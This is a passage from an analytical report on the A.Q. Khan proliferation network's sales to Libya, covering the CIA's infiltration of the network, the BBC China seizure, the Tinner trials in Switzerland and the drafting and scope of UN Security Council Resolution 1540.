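Turkey and South Africa belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and so had promised stricter export controls than Malaysia. Turkish workshops assembled motors, power supplies and magnets for the centrifuges, using parts from Europe and elsewhere. A South African company, Tradefin Engineering, built the equipment for feeding gas into the cascades and withdrawing it. Its owner later admitted to prosecutors that he had known the equipment was for an enrichment plant. Albright and Hinderstein find that membership helped the network, because companies in these countries could buy from other members with almost no checks on the final use.

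Scomi sent its parts to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. According to Albright and Hinderstein, the network's workshops typically used false end-user certificates to ship parts to Dubai, where traders repackaged them and sent them on to Libya. The police found no document at Scomi that mentioned Libya. A Malaysian official checking the paperwork would have seen a local engineering firm selling industrial parts to a customer in Dubai.

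According to the political scientist Alexander Montgomery in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, American and British intelligence services knew by 2000 that Khan was sending technology to Libya. They followed Scomi's parts from the factory to the ship *BBC China*, he writes, which the authorities searched in October 2003. The Malaysian police say that the CIA and MI6 did not approach them until 10 November, after the seizure. Malaysia could have stopped the exports earlier if it had had a catch-all control and someone had told its officials who the customer was. But telling them would have risked alerting the network while the two services were still watching it.

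### What Libya got for its money

Libya had paid the network at least $50 million, by Clary's estimate. Inspectors who examined the P-2 components in January 2004 found them in unopened boxes. None of the parts for the 10,000 machines was a rotating part, and a centrifuge cannot enrich uranium without a rotor. Only the two sample P-2s had come with rotors, one of which appears in a photograph the Institute for Science and International Security published as *P2 Rotor Assembly*.

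Tradefin had tried and failed to make the rotors from maraging steel, the alloy that a Dutch company had shipped to Pakistan in the 1970s. The published evidence does not show whether export controls contributed to this failure or whether the work was too difficult for the company. The network obtained most of the equipment for Libya's new workshop, known as Project Machine Shop 1001, from or through Spain and Italy, and Libyan technicians went to Spain to learn how to use a lathe. Albright and Hinderstein say that the workshop was originally meant to make replacements and additional centrifuges after the network had delivered the first 10,000. If the network could not supply a component, Libya might have had to make it there too.

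By one estimate, Libya could have assembled the plant in four or five years if nobody had exposed the network. That seems too short, because it assumes somebody would have solved the rotor problem. Iran, which had more engineers and industry, had struggled for years with the simpler P-1 centrifuge.

Libya also lacked the gas to put through the machines. It had asked the network for 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride and received about two. The source of the gas is uncertain. Tahir said Khan had told him that a consignment had gone by air from Pakistan, while American and IAEA officials suspected that it had come from North Korea. The IAEA compared the impurities in the gas with samples in its databases but found no match.

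Libya could not make uranium hexafluoride gas from its own large stock of uranium. In the 1980s it had bought a modular conversion plant from a Japanese company, but the plant arrived without instructions for assembly or operation. The plant could produce only the compounds that come before uranium hexafluoride. Libya had ordered equipment for the final step but never received it.

Skills were even harder to buy. Foreign experts trained Libyans on several continents in subjects such as welding, power systems and gas handling, but Libya said none of this training included practical work in assembling or operating centrifuges. IAEA inspectors toured two universities and found only one laboratory that would have been of some use to a weapons programme. Montgomery quotes Khan as saying that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how".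 Khan had a motive to make his sales sound harmless, but in Libya's case the IAEA's findings support his claim.

Albright and Hinderstein trace Libya's weapon documents to information that Pakistan had received from China in the early 1980s. The documents included handwritten notes from lectures by Chinese weapons experts. Libya told the IAEA that it had nobody competent to judge them and had done nothing with them. In May 2004 the agency found this inaction surprising, given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment. By 2008, after visits to military workshops and research institutes, the agency had concluded that Libya could not design or make weapon components, and had found no sign that anyone had tried.

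A lack of urgency may also have contributed. Montgomery cites a suggestion that Libya's leaders saw the programme partly as a bargaining chip. The unopened boxes are only weak evidence for this, because engineers had no reason to unpack thousands of centrifuges they could not complete.

The IAEA was more worried about the network's information than about anything Libya had done with it. Libya handed over two compact discs, one with a full set of P-1 drawings and manuals for assembling and testing the machine, and the other with similar material for the P-2. Libya said it had received the weapon documents only on paper, which the agency called practically impossible to prove or disprove. But members of the network had weapons information in electronic form, some of it more up to date than the document on casting uranium metal that inspectors found in Iran. In 2008 the IAEA called the existence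 of so much sensitive information in this form a matter of serious concern, because it made the designs easier to use and pass on.

Inspectors could remove and account for Libya's centrifuges, but they could never be sure of finding every copy of the drawings and manuals. Albright and Hinderstein feared that surviving copies would form the core of a future network. That danger is real, although Libya had these files for both types of centrifuge and still could not build a plant. The files would be worth much more to a buyer that already had competent engineers.

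### Could Libya have done without the network?

The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, a former adviser to the US State Department, doubts that controls on technology can stop such buyers. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could cover. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

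Kemp argues that the technology needed for a simple centrifuge stayed much the same while ordinary manufacturing improved, so the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he found 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Peter Jenkins, the former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 countries in Kemp's study had no outside help. Kemp estimates, in a passage quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, that a plant able to make material for one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million. Libya paid the network at least twice as much and never got a working plant.

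Kemp's explanation, which he gave to MIT News, is that the difficult part is knowing how to run a research and development programme. He named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions. He accepted that controls on technology can make such weaknesses worse, and he thinks controls also help to limit the spread of more advanced centrifuges. He recommends relying less on controls and doing more about the reasons governments want nuclear weapons, such as threats to their security or a desire for status.

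Other specialists put much more weight on foreign suppliers. Carnegie (2010), summarising a discussion with Albright and the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, says that countries seeking nuclear weapons rarely build their programmes alone and usually get help from other states, companies or smuggling networks. This is compatible with much of Kemp's evidence, because the countries he studied include some, such as Italy and Sweden, that developed centrifuges but never built nuclear weapons. Governments that want a weapon quickly, or have weak industries, may be more likely to look for a supplier, but buying help does not prove that they needed it.

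Iraq is a better test, because it tried to work alone first. ExportControls.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* reports that Iraq began its centrifuge programme in 1987 with an old, unclassified American design and soon had trouble both making components and running test machines. It then turned to a German company, H+H. By late 1988, according to ExportControls.info, Iraq had detailed designs and wanted to make thousands of a different type of centrifuge, but recognised that it could not do so without extensive foreign help. This counts against the claim that nearly any state can build centrifuges unaided. But Iraq worked alone only briefly and wanted a large plant, whereas Kemp's argument is about small plants and simple machines. Iraq might have managed those with more patience.

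Montgomery argues that Khan's help could even slow a buyer down. Drawings and parts do not convey tacit knowledge, the practical understanding that engineers acquire only by doing the work. Khan's customers got a difficult design without the experience of its European developers. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its version, while countries that developed their own simpler machines took an average of two years. Intelligence services also had something to look for, because all the customers used similar parts. For these reasons, Montgomery considers the spread of centrifuges a success for nonproliferation on balance.

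That is hard to accept given what Iran and North Korea later built. Libya's own programme had a European expert for about a decade and still produced no working centrifuge, so the comparison with simpler machines doesn't work for Libya either. Khan's P-1s at least gave it machines to test. Montgomery is more convincing on what Libya could do next, since the network's drawings and crates of parts did not give the country the experience to run a plant.

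Jenkins, who is sympathetic to Kemp's argument, sees controls as a way to gain time. They force a government to develop its own technology and work through the resulting problems, and they can keep it from building high-performance machines. He thinks the Non-Proliferation Treaty has done more than controls to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small, and that its members see a shared interest in avoiding an arms race with their neighbours.

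The value of supply controls therefore depends on the buyer. A country with capable engineers and a well-run programme may be able to avoid them by building simple centrifuges at home. Kemp's cases are good evidence that many countries could do this, but weaker evidence about "nearly all" states, because they come from governments that had already chosen to develop centrifuges. Libya, however, had to buy almost everything, so losing even one essential component could have stopped its plant. That should have made it an ideal target for export controls, but the authorities in the supplier countries let most of its order through. The intelligence services that eventually intervened had learned about the sale by infiltrating the network, not from a licence application.

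## The seizure of the BBC China, Khan's confession and the trials

The CIA infiltrated the Khan network by posing as a supplier. James Lawler, who worked for the agency from 1980 to 2005, described the operation in a November 2025 interview with the Indian news agency ANI. The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan’s nuclear network* reports that he returned to headquarters in 1994 and was assigned to infiltrate and disrupt nuclear supply chains. His officers set up companies abroad that looked like ordinary sellers of nuclear-related equipment. The CIA mapped the network through the buyers who approached these companies, and sold them goods it had secretly made defective. Lawler said that to defeat proliferators he needed to "become a proliferator". Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025), which also covers the interview, adds that no more than ten people at headquarters worked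 on the operation, with support from officers overseas.

Lawler admits that the agency was "very slow". He says it knew Khan was buying for Pakistan but "did not imagine" that he would start selling to others. That is hard to accept as a full explanation. *Turning a Blind Eye Again?*, an Arms Control Association article by Senator John Glenn's former aide Leonard Weiss, reports that Glenn repeatedly warned in the 1980s that Pakistan's nuclear technology would reach the Middle East, and Iran in particular. Lawler also blames limited resources and the competing crises of the Cold War, which fits better with what American officials did about Pakistan at the time.

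### The Tinner family

The CIA's best-known informants were Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Marco and Urs. Friedrich had worked with Khan since the 1970s and specialised in vacuum technology and valves. Urs was the consultant who equipped the Scomi factory in Malaysia, and Marco handled the paperwork. According to the Swiss federal criminal court's judgment on the family (Bundesstrafgericht, *Urteil vom 25. September 2012*, 2012), their accounts received 22.5 million francs between 1996 and October 2002 for orders placed by Tahir, Khan's lieutenant in Dubai.

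It is unclear when the Tinners began working with the CIA. According to Space War's *CIA used Swiss to thwart foreign nuclear programs*, the New York Times reported in 2008 that the agency recruited Urs in 2000 and that he later persuaded his father, Friedrich, and his brother to join him. Friedrich told the court that he alone had made the first contact. *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, by Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial, describes a $1 million contract with a CIA front company, Big Black River Technologies, dated 18 June 2003. Friedrich's answers suggested that the cooperation began only that year, and Urs did not contradict him.

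The judges asked why the family had not reported the network earlier. If Urs had been informing on it since 2000, that would have been an obvious answer, but nobody gave it. This is some evidence for the later date, although the Tinners may have been keeping a promise of secrecy. Montgomery writes that American and British intelligence knew about the Libyan sale by 2000, and they could still have learned of it from other sources. Marco wrote in prison that the Americans had confirmed to him that the customer was Libya.

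The Times also reported that the Tinners helped the CIA pass sabotaged equipment to Libya and Iran, and that IAEA inspectors came across some of it in 2003 and 2004. A CIA spokesman declined to discuss the family but called the disruption of the network "a genuine and very significant intelligence success". The Swiss judges could not establish how much the Tinners had contributed to the disruption. The family refused to give details, and the Swiss government had destroyed the files on their work for the Americans.

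### What was on the ship

In August 2003, workers in Malaysia loaded five containers of centrifuge parts from Scomi onto a ship. OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, a summary of a press report, says that the CIA had penetrated the factory and that spy satellites followed the shipment to Dubai. The network relabelled the parts "used machinery" there and transferred them to the BBC China, a German-owned freighter bound for Libya. The ship had passed through the Suez Canal when the authorities intercepted it on 3 October and diverted it to an Italian port, where officials removed the containers. There is a separate dispute over whether this counts as a success for the Proliferation Security Initiative, which was then four months old.

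Published figures for the cargo vary widely. Weiss reports components for 1,000 centrifuges. The Swiss court counted aluminium tubes and other parts that could have been used in 2,208 centrifuges. IAEA inspectors who examined some of the cargo in the United States in November 2004 found nearly enough parts to build 200 P-1s, but few for the P-2, the machine Libya wanted. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because a ship can carry one type of part for thousands of centrifuges without carrying every part needed to build one.

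The search also missed some motor assemblies. In testimony printed in the House Committee on International Relations' *The A.Q. Khan Network* (2006), David Albright described how the Tinners had allegedly arranged for an unsuspecting Swiss company to make a centrifuge component from material ordered by a Singapore trading company. They sent the component to Turkey, where another member of the network built it into motor assemblies and shipped these to Dubai. American intelligence did not know the assemblies were on the BBC China, and they travelled on to Libya.

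The CIA had been tracking containers from one factory, and the motors joined them only in Dubai. By then the Tinners had been under contract to the agency for more than three months. Either they did not tell the Americans about the motors or they did not know which ship would carry them. Either way, informants inside the network gave the CIA only a partial view of its shipments.

### How the seizure affected Libya

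Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The Swiss court states that the seizure prompted this decision. Lawler gives a similar account. He says American negotiators presented the evidence to Libyan officials, who were silent until one said, "By Allah, you're right. We did have a nuclear program."

Libya had approached Britain in March 2003, and its secret talks with British and American officials had lasted about half a year when the BBC China was stopped. Libya had wanted an end to its isolation for much longer. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions in September 2003, but the American ones remained, and Libya could hardly expect them to be lifted while it had a secret weapons programme.

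The seizure therefore cannot explain why Libya began to negotiate, but it probably helps explain how much Libya gave up. The Scomi containers left Malaysia five months after the talks began, so Libya was still taking deliveries while it discussed disarmament. It may have hoped to keep the centrifuges, or at least to keep them until it knew what it would get in return. Once the Americans had the parts, Libya could no longer deny that it was buying them. It let American and British experts into the country for the first time later that October.

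### Could the network have been stopped earlier?

If the American and British intelligence services knew about the Libyan sale by 2000, they watched it for about three years before stopping a shipment. Most of Libya's deliveries arrived in those years.

The main argument for waiting is that the network was large and spread over many countries. Albright and Rietz estimate that it had more than 50 key people. Arresting a few of them in 2000 would have warned the rest, and prosecutors later had trouble convicting even people whose goods were found on the way to Libya. The services also needed evidence that would persuade Pakistan's government, which had dismissed years of vaguer warnings about Khan. Lawler calls the evidence the CIA eventually showed Musharraf "absolutely incontrovertible".

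Weiss argues that the United States should have acted sooner. American intelligence had tracked Khan for more than two decades, he writes, but Washington made little attempt to break up the network because it put short-term relations with Pakistan first. If Lubbers's claim that the CIA asked the Dutch to leave Khan alone in 1975 and 1986 is true, the delay was even longer.

Weiss is most convincing about the 1980s and 1990s. By 2000 Iran already had the drawings for both types of centrifuge, and its known meetings with the network had ended, so nothing the CIA did after that could have erased that knowledge. An operation against the suppliers in the early 1990s, when Western agencies already suspected Pakistani help to Iran, might have made a difference.

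The case for waiting is stronger for the years after 2000, at least for equipment, because Libya never received the rotors it needed and inspectors later accounted for what had arrived. The case is weaker for information. The weapon documents reached Libya in late 2001 or early 2002, and the network was copying its drawings into electronic form. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reported that computer files Swiss investigators seized from the Tinners in 2004 contained designs for smaller and more sophisticated weapons than the one in the Libyan documents. Nobody can be sure how many copies people had made by then.

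### Khan's confession and pardon

Lawler says that CIA director George Tenet personally told Musharraf that Khan had been passing nuclear secrets to Libya and perhaps to other countries. Musharraf reportedly answered that he would kill Khan. Representative Edward Royce, who chaired the 2006 congressional hearing, said that the seizure had forced Musharraf to confront Khan. Musharraf's memoir, however, dates his meeting with Tenet to September 2003, before the seizure. Musharraf had already seen some of the evidence when the seizure made it public and harder to ignore.

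On 1 February 2004 Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, a senior official of Pakistan's nuclear command, told 20 Pakistani journalists that Khan had signed a 12-page confession admitting that he had given Iran, Libya and North Korea technical help and centrifuge components. Three of the journalists said afterwards they were told that Khan was also blaming others. He reportedly claimed that two associates of Benazir Bhutto, both dead by then, had pressed him to sell, that General Beg had approved the help to Iran, and that two other army chiefs had supported the North Korean deal. His later accusations against the army were therefore not entirely new.

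Khan apologised on television on 4 February. Musharraf pardoned him the next day and called him a national hero. Pakistan kept Khan under house arrest until a court freed him in 2009, but never tried him or any of his Pakistani colleagues. In May 2006 it released Mohammad Farooq, who had allegedly coordinated the network's foreign suppliers and was the last of about a dozen detainees, and declared the case closed.

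Neither the IAEA nor any foreign government ever questioned Khan in person. Representative Gary Ackerman said at the 2006 hearing that American officials gave written questions to the Pakistani government, which passed them to Khan and sent back what it said were his answers. Albright told the same hearing that investigators had a relatively complete picture only of what Libya had bought. Khan could have helped most with Iran and North Korea, whose governments were not cooperating as Libya's was.

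The United States had some leverage to press for access. It was giving Pakistan about $700 million a year in aid and planned to sell it F-16 fighter aircraft. Ackerman had proposed in 2005 to block military sales until Washington had a complete picture of the network, but the committee voted his amendment down. At a second hearing, printed in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *A.Q. Khan’s Nuclear Wal-Mart* (2007), Representative Mike Pence took the opposing view that the United States had to "tread carefully" with a crucial ally against terrorism. Khan was also very popular in Pakistan, and a government that handed him to foreign investigators might have suffered serious political damage. That explains why Musharraf refused to hand him over, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to let the IAEA interview him in Pakistan.

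### The prosecutions

Ackerman counted at least 30 companies and middlemen in ten countries, and complained that very few of them had been held accountable. The table below lists the main cases, with most of the outcomes taken from Albright and Rietz and from the Swiss judgment.

| Accused | Accusation | Outcome | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gotthard Lerch (Germany, 2008) | Helping to build the gas-handling system for Libya's plant in South Africa | Five and a half years, of which he served two | Extradition from Switzerland took a year; the case ended in an abbreviated procedure |
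| Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges (South Africa) | Working with Lerch on the same equipment | Terms of up to 18 years, converted mostly to house arrest | Efforts to get rid of evidence |
| Friedrich, Marco and Urs Tinner (Switzerland, 2012) | Aiding the production of nuclear weapons; in Marco's case also forgery | 24 months suspended, 41 months and 50 months | The Swiss government destroyed most of the evidence |
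| B.S.A. Tahir (Malaysia) | No charge | About four years' detention under a security law | No Malaysian export law covered the parts |
| Henk Slebos (Netherlands, 1980s) | Illegally exporting an oscilloscope to Pakistan | One year, reduced on appeal to a suspended term and a fine | No proof of nuclear use |

A Dutch court convicted Slebos again in 2005 over later exports to Pakistan. Arms Control Wonk's *Urs Tinner* (2006) quotes a text message exchanged by Wisser and Johan Meyer, another of the accused middlemen, after Libya's announcement: "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all." In September 2004, South African police nevertheless found 11 containers of equipment packed for shipping, along with extensive documents. Tahir told investigators that the network had considered flying this equipment to Libya but dropped the plan after the BBC China was seized.

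### How Switzerland destroyed its own evidence

In July 2006 the Swiss justice ministry learned that the material seized from the Tinners included plans for nuclear weapons. On 14 November 2007 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, secretly ordered the destruction of everything the police had seized from them, not only the weapon plans. Albright and Rietz put the total at about 900,000 files on more than 80 computer drives. The justice ministry had warned that the destruction would probably end the prosecution.

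The government argued that the plans were dangerous and that Switzerland, as a country without nuclear weapons, had no right to keep them. It was also under American pressure. According to the justice ministry, Washington wanted Switzerland to hand over the data or destroy it completely. The Bush administration had been asking the Swiss to treat the family leniently, and a trial would have exposed CIA operations on Swiss territory.

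The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary committee that oversees the Swiss intelligence services, rejected most of this reasoning. Its report *Fall Tinner* (2009) points out that the government waited 16 months before considering the risk, that no specific threat existed at that point, and that the government could have made the files more secure. The government also never considered a US suggestion to place the weapon plans with a nuclear-armed state, which would have let Swiss prosecutors keep using them. The committee concluded that destroying everything was disproportionate.

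The order also failed to destroy all the evidence. In December 2008 a prosecutor found a copy of the police's final report in an archive, with 39 folders of attachments. Swissinfo reported that the government then ordered the quick destruction of the sensitive copies too, which again drew protests. Other evidence survived because the Swiss had already shared it with foreign governments and the IAEA. Prosecutors had enough evidence to bring a case but could not be confident of winning it.

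### Why the sentences were so light

The Tinners pleaded guilty in return for short sentences, which the judges openly called too lenient. The judges would have given terms of around five years for what the family admitted, and considerably more for Friedrich. They accepted the bargain because a full trial might have ended without a conviction, and the terms for Marco and Urs almost exactly matched the time they had already spent in custody. The judges gave the family no credit for working with the CIA, which they thought it had done mainly out of fear and for money.

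The law itself caused much of the difficulty. Under Swiss dual-use rules, a company that knowingly exported an unlisted item for a weapons programme without reporting it committed only a minor offence. The war materiel law allowed up to ten years in prison, but it required prosecutors to prove that the accused had knowingly helped someone make nuclear weapons. All three Tinners were evasive about this. Friedrich said he had assumed the centrifuges were for Pakistan, and Marco said his early deliveries were not on the control list because they were not made of the listed materials. The court also had to rule out a peaceful purpose, and reasoned that a country with as much oil and gas as Libya would not have chosen such an expensive route to nuclear energy.

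The secrecy of the CIA operation also hampered the prosecution. Because the files on the Tinners' work for the agency were gone, prosecutors could not show which of the family's later actions had helped the network and which had helped to break it up. They gave the family the benefit of the doubt and brought no charges for conduct after 18 June 2003, the date of the CIA contract.

A fourth man, an engineer, was treated differently. According to the Bundesstrafgericht's *Urteil vom 12. November 2014* (2014), prosecutors accused him of designing an electronic control system for a cascade of 64 centrifuges at Marco's request. They alleged that this work began on 19 June 2003, the day after Marco's family signed with the CIA. The engineer's lawyer argued that the government had destroyed chat records that could have cleared him, and asked the court to drop the case. The judge refused, but said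 that any gap in the evidence must count in the engineer's favour.

The number of countries involved slowed the investigations and prosecutions. Swiss investigators sent 22 requests for legal assistance to 17 countries. Albright told Congress in 2006 that Libya, South Africa and authorities in the Far East had helped, while the United States had not even acknowledged requests that were a year old. Time limits for prosecution were running out. Swiss law also covered acts committed abroad only if they broke an international agreement binding on Switzerland, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty places obligations on governments, not individuals. The network had divided its work so that each supplier saw only a small part of it, and prosecutors in each country also saw only a small part.

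Albright and Rietz believe that the Tinner case is still a strong deterrent. Their own list of people who were never prosecuted makes this doubtful, because it includes the managers of Scomi, several Libyans and many of the subcontractors. Urs and Marco Tinner, who had helped to expose the network, spent longer in prison than almost anyone else in it.

### Tracing the suppliers

The IAEA could collect evidence from all the countries involved, although it could not prosecute anyone. Its inspectors interviewed members of the network, examined the equipment in Libya and part of the ship's cargo, and compared their findings with the purchases Iran had described. The agency used this evidence to compile its list of suppliers and intermediaries in 13 countries. It also passed information to German prosecutors.

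In 2004 the IAEA set up a permanent unit to analyse nuclear trade. Its analysts look for purchases that do not fit what a government has declared. An order for special magnets or high-strength metal may point to centrifuge work years before any uranium reaches a site. The older safeguards missed Iran and Libya at this stage. Orders that companies turn down are also useful, because they show what the buyer is trying to obtain.

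The unit depends on what others choose to tell it. Even the Additional Protocol does not oblige governments to report dual-use exports or refused sales. The IAEA has therefore asked governments to put it in touch with manufacturers, who can voluntarily report suspicious enquiries. Emerson gave the British government such a warning in 1980 about a possible new Pakistani order for inverters. The IAEA then had no office to receive the report, and Britain was not obliged to pass it on.

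## Security Council Resolution 1540 and the export laws it requires

While the Khan network was trading, governments chose whether to take on duties to control sensitive exports by signing a treaty or joining a supplier group. On 28 April 2004, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-State actors and to control exports of the goods used to make them. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, a speech to the Council in March 2026, the British diplomat Jennifer MacNaughtan called the resolution the only universal, legally binding instrument with this purpose.

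### What the resolution requires

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) rests on Chapter VII of the UN Charter, under which the Council can make decisions that bind all UN members once it has found a threat to international peace. The preamble identifies the spread of these weapons and their means of delivery as such a threat. The first three numbered paragraphs then set out what "all States shall" do:

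1. Governments must not give any form of support to non-State actors that try to make, obtain, move or use the weapons.
2. They must pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-State actors from doing any of this, and from attempting, assisting or financing it.
3. They must establish controls at home over the weapons and "related materials". This includes accounting for such items, guarding them, policing borders and brokers, and controlling exports, re-exports, transit and transshipment. Governments must also set up end-user controls, cover the financing and transport of exports, and impose criminal or civil penalties.

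A footnote to the resolution defines a non-State actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. It defines related materials as materials, equipment and technology that could help make the weapons and that are covered by multilateral treaties and arrangements or national control lists. This definition most naturally includes items on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists. If so, centrifuge parts and drawings are related materials even in a country that never joined the group.

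Other parts of the text are looser. The resolution requires "appropriate effective" controls but defines neither word. Customs officers can hardly enforce export controls without a list of goods, yet paragraph 6 only recognises that such lists are useful and calls on states to develop them "when necessary". The resolution also contains no explicit catch-all control for unlisted goods. A country could probably comply with every paragraph and still allow a sale like that of the unlisted aluminium to Scomi, the network's Malaysian supplier.

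### How the permanent members wrote it

In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Security Council for a resolution that would make proliferation a crime, require strict export controls and secure sensitive materials. Britain had been promoting a related idea within the European Union since early that year. It wanted a counter-proliferation committee that would learn from the Council's existing committee on terrorism. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) traces the drafting from these proposals to the final vote.

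Both proposals came before the seizure of the BBC China and Khan's confession, so the public scandal did not start the process. Washington and London already knew about the network, but governments presented the resolution mainly as a defence against terrorists. In February 2004 Bush cited the network's exposure and urged the Council to act quickly. The final text still emphasises terrorism, although Khan's known customers were all governments. Its preamble refers to the Council's list of al-Qaeda suspects, and paragraph 2 singles out "terrorist purposes".

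The five permanent members, each of which has a veto, began exchanging drafts in October 2003 and formally kept the negotiations to themselves until March 2004. *Security Council Resolution 1540*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, notes that they debated for months before including the ten elected members or the public. Datan describes a more open process, in which other governments and campaigners saw early drafts and could comment on them.

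Between 16 and 19 December, the drafters added "equipment and technology" to the paragraph on domestic controls. Without those words, the resolution might not have covered centrifuge parts or drawings. In the same three days, they tied the paragraphs on national laws and controls to Chapter VII and required governments to enforce their controls as well as adopt them.

Early drafts called on states to "interdict" suspicious shipments if necessary, an idea close to the cargo-interception scheme Washington had launched in May 2003. China, the last of the five permanent members to agree, did so only after the others had dropped the word. The negotiators also deleted the phrase "illicit acquisition" because it implied that some countries could acquire such weapons lawfully.

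### Legislating for all states

The vote was unanimous, but the resolution was "not easily adopted", according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. At an open debate on 22 April 2004, Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, objected that a body of fifteen states was making law for all the others. India, which like Pakistan had nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, made much the same objection.

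The objection was serious. Governments usually make international law by negotiating treaties, which each of them is free to reject. Under Chapter VII they had no such freedom, while the five permanent members, all of which had nuclear weapons, could veto any rule they disliked. Datan reports that some states feared the resolution would legitimise a few countries' possession of nuclear weapons, and asked why the drafts did not mention disarmament. The drafters added one reference to disarmament before the debate and another after it.

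Pakistan had another reason to be careful, because it had pardoned Khan only eleven weeks before the debate. In the preamble, the Council promises an effective response to proliferation "henceforth", and none of the numbered paragraphs requires a government to prosecute earlier sales. Pakistan could therefore vote for the resolution without reopening Khan's case.

Supporters replied that the danger was urgent and that treaty negotiations were making no progress. Negotiations on a nuclear terrorism treaty in the UN General Assembly had stalled before September 2001, and efforts to start talks on fissile material had gone nowhere for years. Datan finds that even governments uneasy about the Council making law accepted that it had to act on terrorists' access to these weapons. The Council had also set a precedent after the attacks of September 2001 by adopting Resolution 1373, which required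 every state to make financing terrorism a crime.

The final text meets some of the objections. Each country passes its laws through its own "national procedures", and paragraph 5 protects the rights of members of the existing weapons treaties. The resolution does not authorise anyone to use force, and paragraph 11 leaves further decisions to the Council. Datan still thought it reasonable to fear a broad interpretation, because the United States and Britain had just used an earlier resolution to justify invading Iraq, over the objections of other Council members.

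The resolution's defenders have the stronger argument on whether it was needed, because a treaty would have bound only the countries that joined it, and Pakistan had already stayed out of the most important one, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They have a weaker answer to the objection that the resolution bound countries without their consent. As a compromise, it let each government decide how to comply, which made it easier to accept but also made it hard for anyone else to say that a government had failed.

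### Applying the resolution to the Khan network

Most of what the network did falls under paragraph 3. The first two paragraphs cover weapons and their means of delivery, but the network mainly sold centrifuges, components and drawings, which are related materials. Even the weapon documents that reached Libya count as technology rather than as a weapon.

Paragraph 2 is also difficult to apply to the Khan network because the network's customers were states. It requires laws against non-State actors that make or acquire weapons, and against people who help them. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who sold Libya an enrichment plant was assisting the development of a nuclear weapon, but a defence lawyer could answer that the programme belonged to a state. National law can avoid this problem by also covering help to state programmes, as the Swiss law on war materiel did when prosecutors used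 it against the Tinners. The resolution does not clearly require governments to pass such laws.

The table shows how the duties in paragraph 3 would have applied to four of the network's main activities.

| Activity | Place | Relevant duty | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending centrifuges and drawings abroad | Pakistan | Accounting, physical protection and export controls | Khan in effect vouched for himself |
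| Exporting centrifuge components | Malaysia | Export controls | Scomi's managers apparently did not know what the parts were |
| Arranging orders between companies | Malaysia and Dubai | Action against illicit brokering | The resolution does not define illicit brokering |
| Repackaging parts and sending them to Libya | Dubai | Transshipment, re-export and end-user controls | False descriptions and certificates |

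These acts would have become crimes only where a government chose criminal penalties, because civil fines also satisfy the resolution. In Malaysia, the strongest cases would have been against Tahir and Urs Tinner, who knew far more than the factory's staff. Scomi's managers might still have avoided conviction, but a licensing rule would have given them a reason to find out what they were exporting and given the police a law to enforce.

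The resolution would have made the greatest difference in Dubai, because paragraph 3 requires governments to control goods on their way to another country. A trader who relabelled centrifuge parts "used machinery" could also have faced a penalty in Dubai, without a German or Swiss court having to connect the trader to Libya.

Even so, officials or shipping companies would have had to recognise the cargo. *1540er Issue #4* (UNODA, 2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, describes how the delivery company DHL screens shipments, customers and vendors, including against UN, American and European sanctions lists. Such screening is useful against known smugglers, but it would probably not have stopped a shipment in 2003 from a Malaysian engineering firm to an obscure trading company in Dubai.

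### Does the definition cover the head of a state laboratory?

Under the resolution's definition, a government employee can be a non-State actor if he acts without lawful authority. Khan had lawful authority to enrich uranium for Pakistan. If nobody had authorised him to sell centrifuges, as Musharraf maintained, he was a non-State actor whenever he sold them, even while he ran a government laboratory. The argument is easier to make for the later deliveries to Libya, which continued through Dubai after he had lost that post.

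The answer is less certain if senior officers approved a sale. An army chief's private consent might not amount to "lawful authority", especially if North Korea paid for it, as the disputed letter of 1998 suggests. But Pakistan had no export-control law at the time, so it is hard to know what would have counted as lawful approval. Pakistan's government would have been the first to decide whether Khan had lawful authority, and it had strong reason to describe him as a private criminal. Datan observes that the resolution avoids the question of state responsibility by concentrating on non-State actors.

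If a government openly authorised a sale to another government, paragraphs 1 and 2 of the resolution would not apply. Paragraph 3 might, because its duty to prevent proliferation is not limited to non-State actors. A government that shipped centrifuges to a weapons programme could hardly claim to be maintaining effective export controls. This argument rests only on the wording, and the Council did not empower the committee it set up to rule on such disputes.

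In 2009, the Council adopted Resolution 1887, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The resolution called on states to adopt stricter controls on exports of sensitive nuclear technology, but it left the point unclear by keeping the 2004 definition of a non-State actor.

### New laws in Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia

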